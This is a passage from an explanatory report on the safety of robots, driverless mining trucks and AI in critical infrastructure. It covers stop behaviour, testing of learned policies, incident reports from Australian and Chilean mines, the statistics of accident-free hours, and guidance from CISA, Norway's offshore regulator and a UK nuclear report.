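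Police rejected that account. The head of investigations at the local station said the robot was not AI-powered and simply moved boxes onto pallets. Another officer said security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which probably triggered the machine. Police said in the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* that early evidence pointed to human error more than a fault in the machine, although they were still investigating its design. Police made these statements in the first two days, so they don't settle the cause.

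The death shows the danger of working close to a powered robot during an inspection, but it isn't evidence about learned policies. Protection designed for normal production may not cover a technician who has to stand within the arm's reach. A common safeguard is a three-position enabling switch, which stops the arm if the technician lets go or squeezes hard in a panic.

A learned policy would make such an inspection harder. In the police account, the trigger was a box in front of a sensor, which an engineer could have identified from the machine's design. Nobody could list everything that might trigger a learned policy, so a technician would need the arm isolated from its power or held by a safety-rated stop.

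### When stopping is dangerous

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a physical action halfway can create risks. An arm that stops while pouring molten metal may spill it, and one that loses power while lifting an engine may drop it. Part 1 of ISO 10218 now includes requirements for holding the arm in a safe position if the power fails. Brakes can hold the joints, but the gripper must also keep its grip, for example with a spring that closes it when the power goes off.

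Gill-Lakhowal recommends deciding in advance how each action should end if the robot loses permission to continue. The robot carrying the engine might hold still if someone is underneath and otherwise lower the engine onto the nearest stand. The plan should distinguish withdrawn permission from a fault, because a robot with a broken sensor may not be able to lower anything safely.

A humanoid that balances on two legs is harder to make safe, because it falls over when it loses power. If a 1.7 m humanoid fell like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. A real one would probably fold as it fell and land more slowly, but it could still injure anyone within about 1.7 m. A safety system that cut its power when a person was 1.09 m away would leave that person within reach of the fall.

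The robot could kneel before switching off, but kneeling takes time and requires working motors, sensors and balance software. If kneeling takes 2 seconds and the system needs 0.1 seconds to react, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 3.4 m before the robot is down. The balance controller also becomes a safety function, because people depend on it during the stop. If the controller is a learned model, the stop has the same assurance problem that a fixed arm avoids with a simple stop.

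A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that have to keep balancing. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, described the project in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028. Because they couldn't easily agree on what counts as a humanoid, the standard will cover any such robot that may fall when its power stops, including four-legged ones. Until it is published, the safest choices are a fence that encloses more than the area where the robot could fall, or a wheeled base that stays upright without power.

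### Testing the safety functions

Engineers can test the protection separately from the policy, most directly by replacing the policy with a program that sends the worst commands it can, such as full speed towards a dummy that moves into the scanner's field. If the arm always stops in time, a bad policy shouldn't be able to defeat the protection either. Engineers should repeat the test with the heaviest load and the longest object.

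*Fault injection* means causing faults deliberately to see how the system responds. For an arm with a learned policy, engineers might:

- freeze a camera's picture while the arm is moving
- delay the pictures by half a second
- shift the camera by 2 cm
- disconnect the policy's computer
- cut the power in the middle of a lift.

The arm should reach the planned safe state each time, even if the policy behaves strangely. Gill-Lakhowal also suggests withdrawing permission at random points in a task, comparing the arm's response with the approved plan, and recording how quickly the signal reaches the motors. Random timing matters because a stop that works above an empty table may fail while the gripper is closing on a part.

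### Testing the policy under changed conditions

The safety functions don't cover some hazards, such as wrong parts and dropped objects. These hazards depend more on the policy, so engineers also need scenario tests. The tests should vary the objects, the lighting and the wording of instructions, and count unsafe actions separately from failed tasks. Suppose one policy completes 95 of 100 tasks and leaves the other five parts in the bin, while another completes 97 but drops the other three on the operator's side. The second policy is more dangerous despite its higher success rate.

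Testers have to define what counts as an unsafe action before they start. Their definition might include dropping anything over 500 g, moving a blade towards the operator's position and picking up a forbidden object. They should also count movements that the safety controller blocked. Otherwise, a policy that repeatedly commands movements into the operator's area will look safe because the controller stops them.

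Testers should check separately whether the robot follows instructions. If they ask for a different object without changing the scene and the arm repeats the same movement, its policy is not using the instruction. They should also ask for an object that isn't there, since the arm may take the nearest one instead of waiting.

The number of trials grows quickly. Five kinds of lighting, ten objects and four wordings make 200 combinations. At 100 trials per combination and 30 seconds per trial, testing them all takes about a week without a break. Changing one factor at a time takes about 16 hours but can miss a failure that occurs only when two changes are combined, such as a shiny part under a bright lamp.

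A run of 100 trials without an unsafe action shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of unsafe actions in those conditions is below about 3%. An arm that makes 1,000 picks a day could therefore perform up to 30 unsafe actions daily. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 such trials. It is usually easier to make the unsafe action harmless, for example by removing sharp objects, than to prove that the policy will avoid it.

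### Reassessment after a model update

A learned policy largely replaces the application's task program, so the integrator should review the risk assessment when the model version changes. Some of the earlier evidence is still useful, provided the safety functions are independent of the policy.

| Change | Stopping and distance tests | Scenario tests |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Keep if speed, load and reach limits are unchanged | Repeat all |
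| Heavier or longer parts | Repeat | Repeat with those parts |
| Moved camera or new lighting | Keep if the safety sensors are unaffected | Repeat all |
| New gripper | Repeat | Repeat all |
| New instructions | Keep if the objects are unchanged | Test the new instructions |

An update can raise a policy's overall success rate while making it worse at handling one type of object. For example, the success rate might rise from 90% to 94% while the arm goes from dropping one glass container in fifty to dropping one in five. Engineers should run the old and new versions on the same scenes and compare the results for each object. They should also keep the old version ready to reinstall and prevent the supplier from updating the model remotely without their approval.

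## Driverless trucks and mobile robots on industrial sites

A driverless vehicle can hit someone anywhere it can drive, while a fixed robot arm can only hit people within its reach, so engineers also have to control where the vehicle goes and what else is on its route. The largest such vehicles are the haul trucks that carry ore and waste rock around open-pit mines. Komatsu's 930E, the most common model in the company's driverless fleet, carries 290 tonnes, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). The trucks steer and brake by themselves, although much of their software may follow surveyed maps and fixed rules instead of a learned model. Mobile robots do a similar job on a much smaller scale, carrying shelves and boxes around warehouses.

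### How a haul truck navigates

*Localisation* means working out where the vehicle is. A haul truck typically uses satellite positioning, with corrections from a fixed receiver that reduce the error to a few centimetres. Motion sensors and wheel-rotation measurements cover short gaps in the signal. The software compares the position with a digital map, which surveyors have to update as the pit changes shape. Satellite signals are unreliable indoors, so a warehouse robot usually compares laser measurements of walls and racks with a map, or reads codes on the floor.

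The truck detects obstacles by scanning the road ahead with laser and radar. It doesn't need to identify an object to stop for it, which makes the task easier than driving on a public road. But dust scatters laser light and can look like a solid object, and braking for every dust cloud would greatly reduce the amount of ore the truck moves.

*Route permission* handles vehicles that a truck's sensors can't detect yet. A central control system assigns each truck a stretch of road that doesn't overlap with any other truck's. Crewed vehicles in the area carry equipment that broadcasts their position, and the system places a "safety bubble" around each one. A truck stops if its path would enter a bubble. This works around corners and over hills, but only for vehicles with working equipment and only where the map matches the ground.

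In *remote supervision*, people in a control room assign routes and deal with trucks that have stopped. If one controller looks after 20 trucks and each needs help twice in a 12-hour shift, a request arrives every 18 minutes on average. The controller can probably manage that rate, but requests can also arrive together. If a radio mast fails and ten trucks stop at once, the last one waits 45 minutes at five minutes per truck, and the controller will be tempted to restart them without checking each one.

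A human controller can't prevent a collision that develops in a few seconds. Supervision mainly protects against bad routes and unsafe restarts, which controllers can also cause. In Western Australia some controllers work at the mine and others in Perth, where they can't check the road in person. In AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, the state regulator said that operators must be competent and that checking local conditions is critical. Yet the state's code of practice, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), excludes remote operations centres.

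### Keeping people and machines apart

The 2015 code advises mines to separate driverless from crewed vehicles where possible, control entry to the autonomous area and consider separate roads for light vehicles. Complete separation is rarely practical because people have to repair the roads, water them to keep dust down and refuel machines. Australia's Mining Monthly also reported that no manufacturer had successfully automated the excavators that load the trucks.

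Mines add further safeguards where people and machines have to work together. On 27 May 2019, a semi-autonomous dozer hit a crewed excavator at Wilpinjong coal mine, according to the NSW Department of Planning, Industry and Environment's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019). Australia's Mining Monthly reported that the mine then defined minimum separation distances and fitted excavators with a proximity system that sounds an alarm when a dozer gets close and stops the dozer automatically if it comes closer. Excavator operators can also stop all the dozers from the cab, and anyone entering the area on foot must carry a stop device. The personal device is the weakest of these measures because, unlike the automatic stop, it depends on the person seeing the dozer coming and pressing the button in time.

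Warehouses can mix people and robots more freely, because a small robot stops quickly. The figures below are plausible assumptions for level, dry ground.

| | Haul truck | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded mass | 500 tonnes | 500 kg |
| Speed | 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) | 1.5 m/s |
| Reaction time | 1 s | 0.2 s |
| Braking | 2 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Stopping distance | 42 m | 1.05 m |
| Energy in a collision at full speed | 31 million J | 560 J |

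A mobile robot can detect people with a safety-rated laser scanner, much as a robot arm does, and nearly always stop before touching them. Some warehouses still fence off their storage areas so that the robots can run faster without stopping for people. A person who steps into the road 30 m ahead of a driverless truck has to get out of the way rather than rely on the truck to stop.

### Operating limits

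A truck's operating limits are the conditions in which its owner has evidence that it works. They need to be measurable, or nobody can tell when the truck is outside them. "Suitable weather" is too vague, but "no hauling on the main ramp after 5 mm of rain in an hour" can be checked. The table gives example limits for a mine.

| Condition | Example of a limit | How the site or truck detects a departure | Response |
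|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5 mm in an hour | Rain gauge, wheel slip, reports from crews | Slow down, then stop hauling |
| Dust | Clear detection to 60 m | Shorter sensor range, scattered laser returns | Slow down or stop |
| Road edge | Position error below 0.5 m | Loss of corrections, disagreement between sensors | Stop |
| Radio coverage | A message at least every 2 s | Missing messages | Stop and wait for a controller |
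| People on foot | None in the active area | Gate records, stop devices, onboard sensors | Stop all trucks in the area |

These limits interact. If rain halves the truck's braking deceleration to 1 m/s², its stopping distance from 40 km/h increases from 42 m to 73 m. If dust also limits detection to 50 m, the truck has to slow to about 33 km/h to be able to stop within that distance.

On a downhill ramp with a 10% slope, gravity cancels about 1 m/s² of braking. A truck that could brake at only 1 m/s² on wet, level ground would barely slow down on the ramp. Wheel slip is a poor way to detect a wet ramp, since the truck has to be on the ramp before its wheels slip. The mine needs a rain gauge or an inspection to know when to stop trucks at the top, and the 2015 code gives stopping work in bad weather as an example of a primary control.

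Other departures are hard for the truck to detect. If rain washes away part of the road edge overnight, the truck can follow the mapped lane to within 5 cm and still drive off the edge, so someone has to inspect the road and update the map. Stopping automatically can also create a hazard, because a truck that stops just beyond a bend may surprise the driver of a crewed vehicle behind it. When a truck stops there, the control system should close that stretch of road to other traffic.

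### The 2014 collision with a water cart

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision in Western Australia between an autonomous haul truck and a water cart with a driver. Autonomous trucks were hauling waste rock on a night shift. The controller directed one of them to turn right at an intersection and drive around a loop to get under an excavator's bucket, while the water cart was coming the other way.

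The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked the intersection on the ground. The cart's driver did not expect the truck to turn. The driver tried to avoid it after realising where it was going, but the vehicles collided. The driver suffered minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

| Person or system | Information before the collision |
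|---|---|
| Control system | The new intersection and the truck's assigned path |
| Controller | The order to turn right and drive around the loop |
| Water cart driver | A display for monitoring the truck's path, but no awareness of the turn |
| Truck | A detection of the cart in its path, too late to stop |

The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h. With the braking assumed above, it would take 6.6 seconds and 42 m to stop. If the cart was driving at the same speed, it would cover 73 m in that time, so the truck would have to detect the conflict when they were about 115 m apart.

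WorkSafe WA lists three direct causes: the paths crossed, the mine released the loop for use without marking the intersection or telling people about it, and the truck could not respond in time. Inadequate management of changes to roads in the control system also contributed, as did the driver's incomplete awareness of the truck's path, despite the display.

The display was a weak safeguard because it protected the driver only if they looked at it at the right moment while driving at night. A stronger safeguard would keep a new intersection locked in the control system until someone at the site confirmed that the signs were up. That check takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on the driver's attention.

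The Department of Mines and Petroleum's 2015 code addresses this kind of error. It lists failure to turn a virtual intersection into a real one among the risks that mines should consider. It also calls for approval before anyone changes the system's design or configuration, followed by a review and acceptance testing. A mine that followed the code would treat a new loop on the map as a change to road safety, even though a controller can draw it in a few clicks.

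### Stopped trucks that started again

In a near miss reported in May 2021, two workers were about to board two stopped trucks when both drove off. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's mining regulator at the time, gives the sequence:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two autonomous trucks stopped.
2. Staff believed that the trucks had lost communication and couldn't resume driving by themselves. They sent two operators to recover them manually.
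3. Staff also gave instructions to deactivate other vehicles in the area that had lost communication.
4. While the operators were approaching the trucks, someone deactivated the last of these vehicles, and its safety bubble disappeared.
5. Nothing was now holding the trucks, so they sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command.

One operator climbed into the cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

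The trucks had stopped because of the bubbles around nearby vehicles that had lost communication, though the trucks themselves had not lost it. They were in "exception mode", in which a truck waits for an obstruction to clear, but they needed to be suspended before the operators approached. Indicator lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators didn't notice them. The trucks also failed to detect a person about to board.

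The staff misdiagnosed the fault and then removed the only thing keeping the trucks still. Each step would have made sense if the trucks had been offline. DMIRS says the ability to override critical safety controls contributed to the incident, and suggests that earlier communication problems may have made operators less alert to the danger. The required actions include defining the safe states in which people may approach a truck, making those states recognisable in the field, and assessing the risk before allowing anyone to override a safety control. DMIRS also tells mines to consider moving a stranded truck by remote control, so that nobody has to walk up to it.

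Six years earlier, the 2015 code had listed the hazard of checking failed equipment and restarting a truck remotely without knowing what was around it, but listing the hazard evidently did not prevent it here.

In a similar incident at a Queensland coal mine, communication came back while an excavator operator was returning to the cab, and a truck already positioned for loading began to reverse. It hit the excavator before the operator could move the boom, but nobody was hurt. The inspectorate told mines to review how they start up after a communications outage, according to Australia's Mining Monthly.

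A truck that has stopped because of an outage should stay stopped when the signal returns, until someone confirms that the area is clear. This delays production. A single controller who takes two minutes per confirmation would need 100 minutes to restart 50 trucks, so a mine that adopts the rule also needs enough staff to follow it.

On 12 November 2026, a driverless Caterpillar truck went over a drop in the pit at the Centinela copper mine in Chile. Diario El Zonda's *Un camión sin conductor cayó en una mina de Antofagasta* reports that the link to the control system failed first, but that investigators had not established whether this caused the fall. Nobody was hurt.

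Diario Huarpe's *Camión autónomo cayó en una mina de Chile tras perder señal* reports that a driverless truck fell at a Chilean mine after losing its signal, and that the remote operator could no longer steer it or apply the emergency brakes. If the truck depended on a remote operator for braking, that would be a serious design flaw, because the onboard system should stop it without a signal. Under the Western Australian code, driverless trucks should be at least as safe as crewed ones, even when communication fails. If the onboard system tried to stop the truck, investigators will need to know the slope, the surface and the distance to the edge.

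### Hazards without a fault

In the water cart collision, the truck followed its assigned path, and the radio and sensors may all have worked as designed. Road vehicles have a separate standard for this kind of hazard, ISO 21448, on the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). It covers harm that occurs when a system works as specified but its sensors or software aren't adequate for the situation. A SIL rating doesn't help with these hazards because it limits how often a safety function fails, and these hazards arise without a failure.

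A warehouse robot's laser scanner might sweep a flat plane 20 cm above the floor. It will reliably detect the legs of anyone standing in the way. But if a forklift is parked with its forks raised to 50 cm, the beam passes underneath and the robot drives into them. A more reliable scanner sweeping the same plane wouldn't help. The site could add a camera aimed higher, or require drivers to lower their forks when they park.

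Good brakes and accurate positioning don't keep a driverless truck on its path once the tyres lose their grip. In March 2019, two autonomous trucks lost traction on a haul road at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine and collided, one travelling at about 14 km/h and the other at 27 km/h. BHP blamed heavy rain.

A month earlier, a driverless truck at a Fortescue mine had run into a parked one at low speed. CIO Australia's *Fortescue driverless truck involved in low speed crash* quotes the company's chief executive as saying the crash was "not the result of any failure of the autonomous system". That may well be true, but if so, the mine has to look for the cause in the route, the map, the procedures or the operating limits, and the same conditions could produce the same collision at any other site with the same system.

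Learned models are especially prone to such gaps. A detector trained on pictures from a dry iron ore mine may miss a person in dark clothing against wet coal, even though the software runs as its developers intended. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019) therefore requires developers to consider whether the training data represent the conditions of use and to set the required accuracy for the particular operating environment. The document was a draft for discussion, and its working group said nobody had yet tried the objectives in practice.

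### Standards for mobile machines

ISO 17757 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines for earth-moving and mining. It was still in preparation in September 2014, when the group behind the Western Australian code met the people drafting it to keep the two documents consistent. The ISO standard deals with positioning, digital terrain maps, perception, navigation, communication, the supervisory system and access to the area where the machines work. The 2014 and 2021 incidents involved several of these elements at once, so testing each one separately wouldn't have been enough.

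For driverless industrial trucks, such as the ones that carry pallets in a warehouse, the main international standard is ISO 3691-4. The function that detects people has to meet PL d, the level that most robot arms also need. The standard also divides a site into zones:

- In an *operating zone*, people may be present. The vehicle must detect them, and its path generally needs 0.5 m of clearance on each side so that it can't trap someone against a wall.
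- In an *operating hazard zone*, there isn't enough clearance or protection, so the site needs extra measures such as warnings and a very low speed.
- In a *confined zone*, barriers keep everyone out except authorised staff, so vehicles can run without detecting people.

The type of zone therefore depends on the building as well as the robot. If staff stack pallets along an aisle and reduce the clearance from 0.6 m to 0.3 m, they turn an operating zone into an operating hazard zone. The robot's software stays the same and may not detect the change.

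The US series ANSI/A3 R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers, Part 2 is for integrators, and Part 3, which completed the series in 2026, covers the duties of users. According to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026), Part 3 focuses on the safe operation of robots in daily manufacturing. It filled a significant gap, because the manufacturer and integrator have usually left by the time conditions on the site change, for example when someone stacks pallets in an aisle.

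Mines also have rules for ordinary traffic. WorkSafe WA's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026) gives guidance on traffic management plans, haul road design and maintenance, and the choice and operation of mobile machinery. Good roads matter at least as much for driverless trucks as for trucks with drivers, because a driverless truck can't recognise a badly built bend.

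### How many hours without an accident are enough

Companies often offer a long accident-free record as evidence of safety. Suppose a mine wants to show that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million operating hours, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If failures occur independently at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−rT). To rule out a rate of one per million hours with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%. This requires *rT* to be at least about 3, so the mine needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure.

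The test would take five years with a fleet of 100 trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year. A single failure in that time would make it longer.

| Dangerous failures observed | Hours needed | Time for 100 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 5.0 years |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 7.9 years |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 10.5 years |

The target isn't especially ambitious either. At exactly one failure per million hours, the same fleet would still have one about every 20 months.

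Few suppliers go five years without changing their software. If they release a new version every six months, each version collects 300,000 hours, which is only enough to show that failures happen less than once in 100,000 hours. The mine can also count hours from earlier versions if it can show that the change doesn't affect safety. It could plausibly show this for a new report screen, but would find it very hard to do so for a new obstacle detector.

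Alexander and colleagues treat updates after release as a separate concern, including whether all vehicles should receive a new version at once. A mine could install the new version on ten trucks for the first month, which would give about 5,000 operating hours. That would probably be enough to reveal an error that occurs once in 1,000 hours, but almost certainly not one that occurs once in 100,000.

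An average over all hours can also hide a dangerous condition. If it rains heavily 2% of the time, 3 million hours include only 60,000 in heavy rain. With no failures in those hours, the mine can claim only that the failure rate in heavy rain is below one in 20,000 hours. The constant-rate assumption is also doubtful, because a storm can put many trucks at risk on the same night.

### Evidence beyond operating hours

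Separating driverless trucks from crewed vehicles lowers the reliability that the mine has to prove for the trucks. For example, if a fleet's paths conflict with crewed vehicles 200 times a day, there are 73,000 encounters a year. To keep collisions below one a year, the trucks must fail to avoid the other vehicle in fewer than 1 in 73,000 encounters. If separate roads cut the encounters to two a day, the same collision limit would allow a failure rate of just under 1 in 730.

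Engineers can test the second figure directly. It takes about 2,200 staged encounters without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 730 with 95% confidence, which is feasible on a test road with dummy vehicles. Showing a rate below 1 in 73,000 would take about 220,000. Because separation leaves fewer encounters in normal operation, the mine gets less evidence of how the trucks handle them and has to keep running staged tests.

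*Scenario coverage* measures how many of the relevant situations the tests include. Engineers might combine four types of crewed vehicle, three road surfaces, three levels of visibility, three states of the radio link and two directions of slope, which gives 216 scenarios. Tests that cover all 216 can still miss a situation that nobody listed. Before the water cart collision, an engineer could easily have listed a vehicle at an intersection without thinking of an intersection that existed only in software. Accident reports from other mines are an easy way to find missing scenarios.

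Engineers can also simulate each scenario thousands of times with small variations in speed and timing, but the simulator has to match the real equipment, as with the distillation column. If the simulated truck brakes at 1.5 m/s² on wet clay and the real one at only 1 m/s², the simulated truck stops from 40 km/h in 52 m and the real one in 73 m. The truck would then pass every simulated test with an obstacle between 52 and 73 m away, but would hit the obstacle in reality. Engineers should therefore compare the simulator with braking tests on the mine's own roads, in wet and dry conditions.

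An assurance case brings these results together. Its main claim might be that the trucks are at least as safe as crewed ones on the east haul road, by day, with less than 5 mm of rain in an hour. Traffic records would support a claim about the number of encounters, staged tests would support a claim about detection, and fault injection would support a claim that trucks stop when they lose the signal and stay stopped when it returns.

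Testing cannot remove all uncertainty. The list of scenarios may be incomplete, the simulator may be wrong in ways nobody has checked, and the mine changes as people dig. An honest assurance case includes these doubts and explains how the mine will find out if one of them is justified. A mine can start with narrow limits and widen them later, as Google planned to do with its cooling system. The 2015 code similarly advises mines to start small and build up gradually. EACON Mining Technology's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) describes a gold mine where six driverless trucks run only on the day shift while staff prepare for night work. A gradual start provides protection only if the mine is willing to delay the next step when the results are poor.

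### What the fleet data show

Companies publish a lot about how far their trucks have driven and how much they have carried, but much less about accidents. The last column below shows the strongest claim each distance could support, at 95% confidence, in the hypothetical case that nobody had been injured and the system had never changed.

| Fleet | Published exposure | Best possible claim about injuries |
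|---|---|---|
| EACON, to July 2026 | 120 million km, over 2,500 trucks | Fewer than one in 40 million km |
| Fortescue, 2012 to February 2019 | 24.7 million km | Fewer than one in 8 million km |
| Volvo at Boliden's Garpenberg site | 56,000 km, over 11,000 trips | Fewer than one in 19,000 km |
| Komatsu, to April 2026 | 1,000 trucks, 11.5 billion tonnes | No distance given |

EACON reported its own figures, and its announcement includes no accident count. After one of its trucks hit a parked truck, Fortescue told CIO Australia in a statement that its trucks had travelled their distance "safely". The Volvo project, described in Truck News' *Volvo, Boliden move 700,000 tonnes autonomously at Swedish mine*, showed that the system could complete a real job, but 56,000 km is too short a distance to estimate the rate of rare accidents reliably. Komatsu doesn't give an injury count alongside its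 11.5 billion tonnes, which would be about 40 million loads at 290 tonnes each, though loads vary with the truck.

Incident reports rarely include how many hours the trucks had run. In 2025, a union at BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile warned of a "huge risk" to workers after incidents with autonomous trucks. BHP said one had happened in March and that no people were exposed in the other, which involved a mechanical shovel. Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, also report that 33 driverless trucks were operating there. If each ran 6,000 hours a year, two incidents in a year would be one per 99,000 truck-hours. But neither the union's warning nor BHP's reply establishes that these were the only incidents, or that either could have killed someone.

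Pooling data from autonomous trucks could reveal which kinds of accident keep happening. *Aspectos Humanos de la Automatización y Nuevas Tecnologías en Minería* (2024) counts 1,070 autonomous trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. If each ran for 6,000 hours a year, together they would have logged 3 million hours in under six months. The total wouldn't prove that any one of them is safe, because the trucks use different systems on different roads.

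Any comparison with crewed trucks has to count injuries as well as collisions. When the Centinela truck went over the drop, no driver was in the cab. A driverless fleet could therefore have as many accidents as a crewed one and injure fewer people overall, while putting the remaining water cart drivers and maintenance workers at greater risk than before. To detect this increased risk, a mine would have to report each group's injuries and the hours it spent near the trucks.

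By 2015, Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum classified an autonomous machine's failure to stop on command, or a start without an "all clear", as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. These events are more frequent than injuries, so they can reveal a problem sooner. If mines also reported operating hours and software versions, the regulator could calculate the incident rate for each software release and see whether an update had increased it.

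## Official guidance on AI in critical infrastructure

Western Australia's mines have a code of practice for one type of machine, while operators of power grids, waterworks and refineries have to work from broader guidance that covers AI uses ranging from pump forecasts to chatbots. The broadest is the guidance that CISA published in December 2025 with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It is voluntary, although a customer or insurer could write parts of it into a contract.

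### Passive and active systems

CISA distinguishes passive AI systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control. A company can put a passive system's recommendations through its existing *change management*, the procedure by which staff propose, review and record changes to a plant. For example, if a model recommends a higher alarm limit for a pump, one engineer files a request, another checks it against the pump's manual, and the team records the old limit so they can restore it if needed.

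CISA advises companies to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, both because an active system's errors can escalate before operators notice them and because AI may respond too slowly for some control tasks. Where AI changes the control logic itself, CISA wants points at which a person has to step in, based on a safety threshold, another sensor or a change in the plant's state. For instance, the compressor's AI might be allowed to set any speed between 85% and 95% but need approval to go lower.

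The distinction between passive and active systems does not account well for urgent recommendations. Passive systems are relatively safe because their recommendations go through change management, which takes hours or days. An operator advised to slow a compressor has only minutes and must decide without that review. A company could sort recommendations by how long they can wait and give the urgent ones the same independent protection as an active system.

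### Language models

The guidance is firmest on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. According to CISA, they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. LLMs can hallucinate, which means producing plausible but false answers. For example, a model might tell an operator that a vessel's maximum pressure is 16 bar when the correct figure is 10, and nothing in the answer would show the operator that it was wrong.

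CISA expects companies to use LLMs mainly on business networks, with data exported from the plant, while predictive models typically run closer to the equipment. An LLM on a business network could still summarise the night's alarms for the morning shift. If the summary leaves out an important alarm, the shift may make a bad safety decision, even if they never use the LLM to make decisions. Adelard considers such omissions substantially harder to spot than incorrect information. It thinks a company may be able to justify fairly easily a system that only retrieves documents, but expects much more difficulty with one that summarises them.

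### Testing, data flow, logging and fallback

CISA recommends testing in stages. Engineers start on equipment reserved for testing, where crude simulations let them work quickly. They then move to realistic systems outside production, including *hardware in the loop*, which connects real controllers to a simulated plant. Only then should they continue testing in production. The sequence resembles ENEOS's progress from simulator to distillation column, but CISA sets no criteria for passing each stage. A company could complete every stage with a model that still fails once a week, so the company needs to choose an acceptable failure rate before testing starts.

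CISA prefers that the OT network push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent inbound access. Where data has to reach a business network, the agency recommends one-way transfer through a temporary store that staff can audit. This suits predictive AI well, but autonomous AI running outside the OT network can't work this way because it has to send commands back in. Google's cloud-based cooling controller needs the kind of inbound connection that CISA wants to avoid, which makes the local control system's check on its commands more important.

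The logs should timestamp each entry and identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. If the AI logs in with an operator's account, investigators may be unable to tell whether the AI or the operator closed a valve.

CISA tells companies to include AI failures in their emergency procedures, along with how to bypass or replace the system. It also suggests contracts that give the operator control over disabling AI features and require the vendor to report signs that the AI can give improper advice. Buyers should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection, because if it doesn't, a broken cable can disable a function the plant depends on.

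### Norway's reliance on barriers

Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, commissioned *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024) from the risk-management company DNV. Markussen and colleagues expect petroleum companies to use AI first for documents and software code, in the short term for advice on maintenance and operations, and later to control lifting, drilling and wells. They expect autonomous systems to appear first where they can do little damage, such as in underwater vehicles and drones. This order is a forecast, and Havtil doesn't require companies to follow it.

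The forecast makes sense given how Norway regulates offshore safety. Havtil's rules assume that any component can fail and require independent barriers to stop the failure from becoming an accident. Markussen and colleagues see the main difficulty as detecting an unsafe condition without relying on the system that contains the AI. An automatic shutdown with its own pressure sensor can do this, but a manual override that runs on the same hardware as the AI is not independent. Operators also cannot count on an alarm, because an AI system may keep operating without warning in situations its training did not cover.

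It is much harder to show that a plant is safe when an operator has to recognise danger from scattered clues and press a button in time than when the shutdown is automatic. Adding AI may therefore force a company to replace a manual shutdown with an automatic one, including new sensors and logic, and the project's budget should allow for that. Some equipment has no safe way to stop. For example, a drilling rig that holds its position with thrusters can't simply switch them off, so it needs a second, independent control system.

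The standards also recommend claiming at most a tenfold risk reduction for a barrier that a person has to activate. Suppose an AI controller creates a dangerous condition once in 10 years, and the company wants no more than one accident in 10,000 years. The company needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. It can claim at most a factor of 10 for the operator, so other independent barriers have to provide the remaining factor of 100.

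Markussen and colleagues don't expect AI in safety functions in the near future because the burden of proof is so high. They expect a lower threshold for using AI in control systems, and they find few established standards for advisory and planning systems. The lack of standards matters because AI advice can weaken a safety function even when the function itself contains no AI. One of their examples is a company that uses AI analysis to justify testing equipment less often. If a shutdown valve develops hidden faults at a rate of 2% a year and technicians test it annually, it will be faulty about 1% of the time on average. Testing it every two years doubles that to about 2%, which moves the valve from the edge of SIL 2 into SIL 1.

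### What the UK nuclear report would require

Adelard sets out three ways to justify using AI on a nuclear site. The company can show that the plant tolerates the AI's failures, that other equipment or people prevent those failures from causing harm, or that the AI removes a greater risk than it adds. For example, a robot that enters a radioactive cell might sometimes knock over a container, but it spares a worker the radiation dose. The last justification is easy to abuse. A fair assessment compares the AI with the best conventional alternative, which here might be a remotely controlled robot.

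Assurance gets harder as the AI is given more authority. If the AI provides information, operators need other sources to check it against. Advice is harder to check, partly because, according to Adelard, current "explainable AI" doesn't give explanations that are both correct and understandable. If the AI controls one valve within limits, engineers can list the ways it can fail, such as opening the valve too far, but they can't predict when it will fail. A small amount of sensor noise may also make it open and close the valve repeatedly.

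Listing every possible sequence of actions is unlikely to be feasible for a fully autonomous system. Adelard would in practice restrict such systems to uses that don't affect safety or that have firm external limits, such as a robot in an enclosed space. It recommends developing assurance methods for limited control before attempting full autonomy.

The table compares the three sets of advice.

| Use of AI | CISA | Markussen and colleagues | Adelard |
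|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Use change management and log the outputs | Check that people can detect bad advice independently and in time | Give operators the information and competence to judge it |
| Limited control | Add points for human intervention and a fallback | Provide independent control or shutdown, or keep people away | Bound the outputs and let operators intervene |
| Broad autonomy | Limit it without a human in the loop | Start where little damage is possible | Allow it only if all possible behaviour is safe |
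| Critical safety functions | Keep language models out of safety decisions | Meet the full SIL requirements | Accept that AI may not be an option |

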